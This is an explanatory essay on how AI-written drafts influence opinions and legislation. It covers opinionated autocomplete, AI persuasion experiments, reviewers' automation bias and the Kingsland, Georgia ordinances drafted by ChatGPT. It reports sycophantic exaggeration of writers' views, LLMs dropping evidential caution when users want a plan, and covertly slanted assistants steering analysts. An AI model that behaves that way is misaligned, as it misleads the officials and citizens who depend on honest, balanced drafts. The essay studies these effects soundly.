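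An AI's wording similarly influences what people write. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) compares texts people wrote with and without an AI suggestion. Those written with a suggestion shared more of its words, followed its structure more closely and took a similar tone on particular points, although their overall meaning was not reliably closer to it. The effect was strongest when the AI supplied a finished answer instead of an outline. Anchoring can also accompany better work. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, described in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), story ideas from an AI made individual writers more creative and also drew their stories towards the AI's suggestions.

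In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph giving their opinion on each of three political proposals. An LLM then wrote a version based on the writer's paragraph, bullet points or a score for how far the writer agreed with the proposal. The writers had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually very slightly, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better.

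Readers who didn't know that AI was involved rated the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and their writers 7.8 points more confident. Most of the writers had said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme. The experiment doesn't show that their private opinions changed, but an official reading consultation letters sees only the opinions people signed. People with more at stake might have edited more.

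The official would also see less variety than there is. On 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged, the AI versions were more alike than the human ones, partly because the AI changed some people's writing far more than others'. It raised the apparent confidence of people whose own paragraphs sounded unsure by about 18 points, compared with fewer than 3 for people who already sounded confident. The three LLMs in the study, from different companies, changed the writing in the same directions on nearly every measure. They also made writers sound friendlier and less angry, which would make it harder for the council to tell how angry a street's residents are about its holiday flats.

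Each resident still has a reason to write with AI. Röttger and colleagues gave readers real money to entrust to the author of a paragraph. Readers handed over more when AI had written the paragraph, and AI paragraphs also changed more minds. A resident who writes badly may therefore get a hearing closer to the one a solicitor gets, but the council ends up with a poorer idea of what its residents think.

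A text's position on the page can add to its influence. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who saw an AI summary above ordinary search results moved towards its stance in both their attitudes and the policies they supported. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes further than one in the middle, but position made no such difference to support for policies. The explanatory note at the front of a bill may also have more influence because it comes first.

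### Writing with a tool that has a view

In these studies people mostly received a text and reacted to it. An autocomplete tool suggests words while somebody is writing, and the first large experiment on how this affects opinions was done before chatbots were common. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early LLM, and offered to continue their text whenever they paused. For half of the people with an assistant, GPT-3 had a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad.

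Five hundred other people then judged the sentences. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing unaided to argue that social media is good, and participants with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. More surprisingly, participants' answers to a later survey also differed. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations in one direction and 0.19 in the other, which psychologists would normally call small.

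Laziness explains only part of the assistant's effect on what people wrote. People who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most closely, but people who took four to six minutes followed it too, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand, because people who have just stated a view tend to stick to it. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but without those earlier opinions the survey can't show which individuals changed their minds.

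Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues published a larger follow-up in March 2026. She told PsyPost, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, that she was motivated partly by how common these suggestions have become in products such as Gmail and Google Docs. Her team moved from social media to questions that legislatures decide, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. The two experiments included more than 2,500 people in total, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who didn't.

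Scientific American reports that opinions shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Jakesch and colleagues had considered one explanation, that people infer their opinions from what they write. That can't fully explain the shift if it also occurred in people who rejected every suggestion.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer a better explanation. They interviewed 19 people directly after a similar writing task, playing back a recording of each session and pausing where a suggestion had appeared. People described starting with a thought of their own, stopping to phrase it, and then finding a complete sentence on the screen. They then decided whether they agreed with that sentence, which is easier than thinking of one. They accepted many points they would never have come up with, as long as these didn't contradict their views, and added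 examples from their own lives. One participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted a series of criticisms instead, and explained, "Ultimately, no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" Others rejected a suggestion and wrote a rebuttal, which kept them on the AI's topic.

The logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment fit this account. Participants took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people writing unaided. The interviewees nevertheless felt in control because they could refuse or rewrite anything. But much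 like the council choosing between 65, 70 and 75, they had no say over which options they were given.

### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Most people in these experiments didn't notice the assistant's bias. In the 2023 study, 10% of participants whose assistant supported their opinion thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those whose assistant opposed their opinion, 30% thought so, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Roughly three-quarters of participants in the Williams-Ceci experiments also called them balanced and reasonable. A legislator's report that the AI was even-handed is therefore weak evidence that it was, particularly if she agreed with it.

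Warnings have done little so far. According to Science News, Williams-Ceci's team tried a notice similar to ChatGPT's warning that it can make mistakes, and people were still open to influence. Such a notice may address the wrong problem, because it prompts people to look for errors, and an argument against the death penalty can be one-sided without containing any.

Röttger and colleagues tried a more specific intervention with 669 new writers. Some saw a pop-up saying that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, and had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a version. They edited the AI's text no more often than the other writers and liked it no less. The experiment tested what people did with a draft, not what they believed afterwards, but it suggests that ignorance of this effect isn't the main difficulty. People seem to want the clarity and confidence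 of the AI's text enough to accept that it makes their opinions seem more extreme.

### Being argued round

An LLM can also argue its case, and by 2026 LLMs were very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. As a baseline, another group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

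The human persuaders were paid, and the better ones could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
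| Debaters who returned for coaching | A further 8 hours or so with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years, increased the average gift by about 7p over the baseline, and the AI by about 21p.

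The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. But the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so the AI may have lost its lead because the slower pace helped people think of objections. Either way, an LLM that attaches twenty pages of justification to a draft ordinance is writing without the limits that removed the AI's lead.

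Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about people's settled beliefs but less so about legislation, because a council that voted the same evening would vote under the full effect, and the ordinance would remain in force after most of the effect had faded.

In these experiments, the AI, debaters and canvassers were all trying to persuade online volunteers. Jakesch, Bhat, Röttger and their colleagues likewise recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and none of them tested councillors or officials on a text that they would have to vote on and defend. Experience of the subject might protect officials, but perhaps only slightly. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about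 the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Procedure may protect officials better, because a councillor usually hears a colleague's objections to a draft, whereas the volunteers heard only one side for a quarter of an hour.

### Which way the drafts lean

In most of these experiments, researchers chose which side the AI would favour. In the 2023 study, 86% of the complete sentences that GPT-3 suggested took the intended side, and Jakesch and colleagues chose such a strong slant to find out what was possible. A clerk's drafting tool normally has no instruction to take a side, so its effect on people's opinions depends partly on how strongly it leans by default.

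*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites studies that found LLMs systematically biased towards Western values. This bias probably matters more to a parliament in Kazakhstan than to a council in Ohio, but the council would find it harder to spot because most of its members share the same assumptions.

Enríquez and his co-authors also describe LLMs as sycophantic, meaning that they tend to tell people what they want to hear, and warn that this can amplify extreme views. The British writing study supports this concern. Its 100 political proposals were balanced between left and right, and the AI versions made writers' stances look stronger overall. In the setter model, a tool that pushes everyone further in the direction they already favour doesn't move the median voter, so it doesn't help the setter. But it leaves fewer people near the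 middle, which would make it harder for a committee to negotiate a compromise.

This exaggeration has proved hard to correct. Röttger and colleagues instructed the AI to preserve the writer's stance, but this made no significant difference. They then had the AI write several versions and used software trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's own position. That cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI's text in 49% of cases, down from 59%, so companies that sell writing tools have little reason to adopt the method.

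### Learning or undue influence

People who change their minds after reading a machine's draft may be better informed as a result, and treating every change as manipulation would favour whatever they thought before they read anything. Councils hold hearings so that members can change their minds, and Enríquez, Pei and Pentland cite research on organised public deliberation in which people learned facts and revised their opinions in response to evidence. One of Bhat's interviewees said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. Similarly, if a machine's draft reminds a councillor that some owners only let a spare room, and she stops supporting a total ban, the draft has helped her.

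Enríquez, Pei and Pentland would not accept technology that distorts the information people need, limits their options without their knowledge or presses them towards a particular conclusion. That is a sensible starting point, but all advocacy presses people towards a conclusion, including councillors' attempts to persuade each other. It helps to look for signs of unacceptable influence that somebody could check.

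**Accuracy** matters because nobody learns from a false claim. In the persuasion experiments, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants were almost no more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were wrong. Inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to a feeling of having learned a lot, so that feeling is no guide to accuracy. Accuracy also varied widely between LLMs, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. The participant who found that the criticisms "weren't wrong" discovered that an entirely accurate draft can still mislead by what it omits.

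**Disclosure** of a tool's slant is a matter of fairness, because it gives people the chance to object, ask for a second draft or discount what they read. But nobody should count on it to cancel the slant's effect on their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive, and the warnings described above did no better.

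The most revealing check is whether an opposite draft would have moved the same person equally far the other way. If so, her new opinion depends more on which draft she received than on anything about holiday rentals. Jakesch and colleagues ran a similar test on groups rather than individuals, and found shifts of almost equal size in both directions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite even starker results in which AI talked some people out of conspiracy theories and others into them. Hackenburg and colleagues' own experiments can't settle the question, because the persuaders argued for a fixed position on each issue.

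Equal shifts in opinion don't quite prove undue influence. The favourable assistant may have taught people about real benefits of social media and the critical one about real harms, but whoever chose which side each group saw still steered their opinions. A better test would give everyone both drafts and vary only the order. People who are weighing the arguments should reach roughly the same opinion whichever draft they read first. If they still lean towards the first draft after reading the second, they are anchored to it.

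The test is easy to prepare, because an LLM can write the opposing draft in minutes. But a council of seven is too small for it, since one stubborn member would skew the result. A town would have to run it on a few hundred people before buying the tool. It could also ask them to write down their own views before they see either draft. Mor Naaman, who worked on both of the autocomplete studies, told Science News that he writes down his own view before he turns to AI.

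## Why reviewers miss faults in machine drafts

A council that has kept its own view of holiday rentals still has to check that the draft carries out that view. This check, which defenders of AI drafting usually point to, protects the council only if somebody reads the draft closely. Long before LLMs, psychologists were studying people who check a machine's work, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. They call the usual failing automation bias, the tendency to check too little and so follow automated output or miss what it fails to flag.

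### Wrong clauses and missing clauses

A reviewer makes an error of commission when she accepts something wrong in the machine's draft, such as a clause that fines the guest instead of the owner. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the machine gave no sign of it, as a pilot might miss a fault when no warning light comes on. In a machine draft, the problem is usually a missing clause, such as an appeal procedure or a transitional rule for existing owners.

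Missing clauses are harder to catch because nothing on the page prompts the reviewer to think of them. She has to compare the draft with her own list of what an ordinance needs. In tests by Yang and colleagues, LLMs were least reliable at supplying conditional requirements without being asked, and exemptions and transitional rules are requirements of this kind.

Most experiments test only commission, because researchers can plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it. A medical study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), gives a hint about omission. When the AI could withhold its advice, automation bias did less harm overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present (false negatives). They may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

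Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained such errors mainly by how people divide their attention, rather than by carelessness. People become complacent about a machine when other tasks compete with it for their attention. A busy person attends to whatever seems to need it, and a machine that is usually right seems to need little attention. She therefore checks its output less often, or looks at it without taking it in. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, which seems to justify checking even less, and by the time a serious fault arrives she is out of the habit. The pattern is hard to break because each step is fairly reasonable.

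"Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it. The EU AI Act's requirement that people overseeing high-risk systems be made aware of the tendency may therefore not be enough. Review by a committee may not be enough either, because each member can assume that the others have read the details, such as a schedule at the back of the proposal.

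### When a better drafter lets more faults through

The attention account implies that reviewers will relax as LLMs improve. Whether the public ends up with better laws then depends on which changes faster. Suppose a draft has n clauses, a share p of them are faulty, and the reviewer catches a share d of the faults. On average, the number of faults that escape is

n × p × (1 − d)

The figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

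| | Clauses | Fault rate | Faults in the draft | Share caught | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker drafter, watchful reviewer | 60 | 5% | 3 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Better drafter, less watchful reviewer | 60 | 2% | 1.2 | 40% | 0.72 |
| Better drafter, reviewer at break-even | 60 | 2% | 1.2 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Much better drafter, no reviewer | 60 | 1% | 0.6 | 0% | 0.6 |

The better LLM makes 60% fewer mistakes than the worse one, yet more mistakes become law because the reviewer now misses three in five instead of one in five. She could have relaxed a little without letting more mistakes through than before, but once she catches fewer than half, the town would have been better off with the worse LLM and a more alert reviewer.

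In the last row, a good enough drafter with no reviewer does as well as a poor drafter with a careful reviewer. This is a problem for anyone who defends review purely by its results. But the count gives equal weight to a misspelt street name and a fine ten times too high, and an unread ordinance still fails the test of understanding, however few faults it contains.

The formula also counts only the clauses in the draft, so errors of omission need a separate calculation. If an ordinance needs 20 provisions, the LLM leaves out 10% of them and the reviewer notices 30% of the gaps, the reviewer will miss 1.4 gaps on average, about twice as many as the wrong clauses in either of the first two rows. (These numbers are illustrative too.) Easier drafting may also increase the number of clauses. A council that receives three times as many ordinances of the same quality will pass three times as many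 faults even if its reviewers stay equally alert, and they will have a third of the time for each ordinance.

### Why a policy draft is harder to check than a diagnosis

Doctors make these errors even when there is a right answer to compare with. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The important question was whether the figure was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of that line. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. The 7% understates the danger of bad advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

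The researchers could work all this out because each sample had a true percentage. There is no such figure for the number of nights that makes a rental short-term. Suppose the machine draft defines a short-term rental as "a let of fewer than 30 consecutive nights". The definition looks routine, but it means the ordinance treats a nurse on a three-week contract as a tourist. A reviewer looking for mistakes won't find one, since the definition is clear, lawful and consistent with the rest of the text. The council has made a policy choice without noticing it, and nobody can tell whether to count the clause as a fault in the formula until somebody asks the council what it wanted.

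Fluent prose also makes faults in an LLM's draft harder to spot. Muddled thinking in a junior colleague's draft often produces muddled sentences, which show the reviewer where to slow down. An LLM can write just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, adds that LLMs use the same voice in every field, so a reader without expertise has few ways to judge whether the advice is sound.

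*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on which faults people catch. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a statement of the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves and planted errors like those LLMs had made in earlier work.

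Participants corrected 82% of the simple slips, such as confusing two digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They corrected only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong statements and 55 on correct ones, so they apparently didn't slow down for the wrong ones.

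A single detection rate is therefore misleading. With those rates and three faults in a draft, the formula gives an average of about half a fault missed if all three are slips, and two if catching them requires understanding the rules. The participants were online volunteers, and they read emissions tables rather than ordinances. But the same ranking is plausible for ordinances, and a reviewer who has just corrected four typing errors may well feel that she has done her job.

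The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the same experiment to show that people correct an AI less often when correcting takes effort. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the others did. The effect was modest and didn't lower their overall accuracy, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. On a council, objecting takes much more effort than typing a number, since a member who dislikes a clause may have to draft another and find a majority for it.

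Two obvious remedies did little. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect, and people who saw three wrong statements in a row at the start were no better at spotting errors later. Participants' attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured for a little under half of them a week earlier, mattered more. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct statements. A committee might therefore want at least one member who is sceptical of AI.

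### Do officials defer to machines?

Officials may be more careful than volunteers, and the best-known test of this found little automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert.

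The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means that people follow automated advice mainly when it agrees with their existing beliefs. Participants were selective in the same way with the human expert's advice.

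The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The two researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more cautious, but nobody knows how long such an effect would last.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust an algorithm *more than an expert*. An official who accepts bad advice from both would show no automation bias by that measure. The study also used predicted scores, which are easier to challenge than sixty clauses of finished prose. Selective adherence may be the bigger worry for machine drafts, because it is hard to see in a normal committee meeting. A councillor who distrusts landlords will scrutinise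 the exemption for spare rooms and skim the fine. Her colleague who owns two flats will do the reverse, and both will sincerely say that they checked the draft.

Other research gives some support to the idea that expertise and a personal stake help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the nine paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identified aircraft with an AI's advice. Cadets at West Point, the American military academy, showed automation bias in 3.9% of their responses, compared with 9.0% among the general public.

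This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey, who claimed that experts are affected, but not that they are affected as badly as everyone else. Still, the reviewer's expertise in the subject matters. A parliamentary drafter checking a note on a tax bill resembles the pathologists. A part-time councillor who has to approve an AI-drafted flood bylaw knows her ward well but is probably new to hydrology.

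The most relevant recent experiment tested professional analysts instead of officials. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases*, relaying an Al Jazeera report, says that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked 50 analysts to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether its advisory programme worked and should expand. Each analyst made four choices between two well-argued options before giving a recommendation. Unknown to them, Anthropic had set each analyst's AI assistant to favour one of the two. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, while the company would have expected a roughly even split. Those who already had an opinion abandoned it in 60% of cases where the assistant disagreed.

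The experiment used a single task and deliberately slanted assistants, so the 86% figure doesn't estimate what happens in an ordinary office. But the task was closer to policy work than work with aircraft or tissue samples is, because neither option was wrong. With no error to find, the analysts' expertise was of little help. Afterwards, 77% used the AI's arguments to explain their decision, but only 15% named the AI as the source of their reasoning. Someone who later asked the analysts for their reasons would often have heard the AI's arguments presented as their own.

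### Advice that goes further than its evidence

A machine draft often includes reasons for its proposal, and the reviewer has to check those too. For example, towns with a cap on holiday lets might have lower rents than towns without one. The cap may have lowered the rents, or a cap may have been politically easy to pass only in towns with slack housing markets. A careful adviser would say that the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

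Okumura tested whether LLMs are that careful. He wrote six scenarios about organisations that had adopted generative AI. Each described a correlation too weak to support a causal claim, with a flaw such as a missing control group. He gave them to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and two versions of Claude (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6), and ran 60 trials per model in each of two conditions. In the academic condition, he asked the LLM to scrutinise the evidence. In the practical condition, he asked for the sort of help a manager wants. He counted an answer as cautious only if it acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient, identified what was wrong with it and proposed a way of finding out more.

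The four LLMs were cautious in 91.7% to 100% of trials in the academic condition, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% in the practical condition. Among prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or the reasons for one, 1 answer in 200 was cautious. The LLMs could evidently detect the problem, since they identified it when asked to scrutinise the same figures, but their answers mostly omitted it when the user seemed to want a plan.

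None of the scenarios involved legislation, but a request for "a preamble explaining why the town needs a cap" is plainly practical. The preamble would probably contain no warning about the comparison between towns, so the reviewer could not learn from it which claim to examine. Common sense may not help her either. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested LLMs on published findings in economics and social science and found that they fail systematically when the true result is counter-intuitive. A reviewer relying on intuition is likely to be wrong about the same cases, and the LLM's agreement will feel like confirmation.

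A reviewer who can consult an AI may also become less willing to admit that she doesn't know something. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports on experiments by Valerio Capraro and colleagues, not yet peer reviewed, that asked people about small details in films and let them decline to answer. In the first experiment, people working alone declined 36% of the time, while those who could consult an AI declined only 6% of the time. Across the experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. The researchers had picked questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the fall in accuracy can't be generalised to other AI advice. The drop in how often people declined to answer is more informative, and small financial penalties for wrong answers reduced that drop but didn't eliminate it.

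Looking up a draft's claims can make a reviewer more likely to miss its faults. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people use online research to check long answers by GPT-4, an LLM from 2023. The participants became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. Fourie and colleagues advise policymakers to treat everything an LLM produces as unverified until they check it against original sources. This is sound advice, but a reviewer who searches for support for a claim will usually find some, so she also needs to search for reasons to reject it.

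### Reviewers who no longer draft

Many reviewers built their mental list of what an ordinance needs over years of drafting. If LLMs take over the drafting, experienced staff may forget the list and their successors may never learn it. The share of faults that reviewers catch would then fall slowly, and nobody would notice until a bad fault got through.

The best measured evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the months after, a drop of about a fifth. The doctors were experienced, and a missed adenoma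 is an error of omission.

But the study was observational, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. It covered only a few months, which seems quick for a skill to decay. The doctors may instead have grown used to a machine pointing things out. That would be a change in attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study also measured how well the doctors worked alone, not how well they checked the AI's work.

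A smaller study of pilots suggests that automation erodes thinking skills before hand-eye skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots, even those who rarely practised, could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. By analogy, a drafter who has relied on an LLM for five years might still write an elegant clause but no longer notice that the ordinance lacks an appeal procedure.

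The experiments described in Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) come closest to the task of reviewing. Over time, people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on ones that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Spatola gives no figures in the article, and the result could again reflect reduced attention as much as lost skill.

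No comparable measurement exists yet for legislative drafters, and there are reasons to doubt that the same will happen to them. Good editors often write little, and checking drafts all day is a kind of practice. Some of what reviewers contribute, such as knowing which street floods, is not a drafting skill. Fourie and colleagues still want policymakers to keep the ability to do the work without an LLM. An office could do that with little extra effort by drafting one ordinance in ten by hand, which would also give it human drafts to compare with the machine's.

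### AI as a second reader

If reviewers fail mainly because their attention runs out, software is an obvious remedy, since it doesn't tire. The Estonian error-finder found the casino tax loophole after people had missed it. An LLM can check whether every cross-reference points to an existing provision and whether "owner" means the same thing in clause 4 and clause 51. It may be most useful for finding omissions, since it can compare a draft with fifty similar ordinances and list what they contain that the draft doesn't.

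In the second half of his experiment, Okumura replied to each practical answer that lacked caution with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Between 71.4% and 100% of the new answers included the missing caution, depending on the LLM. He suggests having one AI write proposals and another audit their causal claims. But the evidence in all six scenarios was too weak for a causal claim, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the same sentence would also make an LLM weaken or withdraw a claim that the evidence supports. This matters for his suggestion because people soon ignore an auditor that objects to everything.

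Recchia and colleagues gave 192 volunteers difficult questions, 75% of which GPT-4 answered correctly. Half of the volunteers read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before they talked to the AI. This improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy in making decisions and improve results in creating content, which is unhelpful when people leave the writing to the AI and do the judging themselves.

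Whether a second reader helps depends on which faults it finds. In the earlier example, the better drafter leaves 1.2 faults in 60 clauses and the reviewer catches 40% of them, so 0.72 escape. If an AI checker catches half of what she misses, the number falls to 0.36. If it finds only slips she would have caught anyway, the number stays at 0.72. If it catches 30% of the faults and she is so reassured that she stops reading, the number rises to 0.84. These figures are also illustrative. A checker built on the drafter's LLM, or on one trained on much the same text, is likely to share some of the drafter's blind spots.

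An AI checker could be most useful on value choices, where it doesn't need to know the right answer. A clerk can ask it to list every choice in the draft that the council's instructions didn't settle. The list would include "thirty nights", so a reviewer who would never have queried that definition could see that the council has to decide it. The list may be incomplete, but it is still better than a finished draft with no open questions marked.

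A town could also test how well its reviewers find faults. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to measure how many their screeners catch and to keep them attentive. An LLM could similarly plant a few faults in a draft, including a missing clause or two, and the clerk would count how many the committee found. Before the vote, the clerk would have to correct any that the committee missed.

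## How officials have handled AI drafts in practice

In autumn 2025 the council of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, adopted a package of water rules that ChatGPT had written in three minutes. The package included a fee that the city's water superintendent now calls an error, although he had read the ordinance before the vote.

The details come from Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), by the reporter Steven Hsieh. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, gave Hsieh the full history of his free ChatGPT account, which held 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Spell opened ChatGPT a few times a week in 2024 and several times on almost every weekday by spring 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of Hsieh's findings, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. He has run the city's administration since 2014 and often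 does work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer. The City of Kingsland's *Kingsland Honors City Manager Lee H. Spell* (2025) marked his 40 years of public service in the same month that he commissioned the water rules.

### A water ordinance in three minutes

In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT, in one sentence, for an ordinance on backflow, which is water running the wrong way through a pipe, for example from a lawn sprinkler into the public supply. Many cities require devices that prevent it. ChatGPT wrote an ordinance and offered a "fully formatted ordinance" with definitions and a transition plan. Spell typed "yes" 40 seconds later. He typed "yes" again when ChatGPT offered an accompanying resolution setting fees and inspection intervals, and again when it offered a guide for city staff and water customers. The conversation took three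 minutes, according to *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. Two weeks later the council approved the package almost word for word.

Spell had asked ChatGPT for an ordinance, and it suggested the fee resolution as well. As in the setter model, he could refuse each offer but didn't choose what was offered. Tom's Hardware links this to a product change: OpenAI had tuned its newer models to suggest next steps more readily, and GPT-5 had become Spell's default that August. OpenAI's decision about how ChatGPT should end its answers therefore helped determine which texts reached a city council.

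Brian Gaddy, the water superintendent, told Hsieh he didn't recognise the $50 inspection fee. He also said the $25 registration fee for each device should have been a one-time payment. Under the adopted text, owners must pay it every year, so the owner of one device would pay $250 over ten years instead of $25. Gaddy had read the ordinance, but he could have read it carefully without seeing the fees if they appeared only in the accompanying resolution.

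The fees do badly on the four-part test. The council could presumably have amended or rejected the package, but the session had produced only one version of it. Council members are unlikely to have understood fees that the head of the water system didn't know about. The evidence on responsiveness is unusually direct, because the official with the most relevant view thought people should pay once and the text required them to pay every year. Spell commissioned the package and can answer for it, but that doesn't justify the annual charge.

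Spell also couldn't remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance in a Kingsland ordinance that keeps tiny homes about 500 feet from existing single-family subdivisions. When Hsieh asked about the reasons for part of a resolution that suspended apartment building, Spell told him that he would have to ask GPT, El País reports. The 500-foot distance may be sensible, but a resident who wants to put a tiny home 400 feet away is entitled to hear why she can't, and the city manager doesn't know whether anyone at city hall had a reason.

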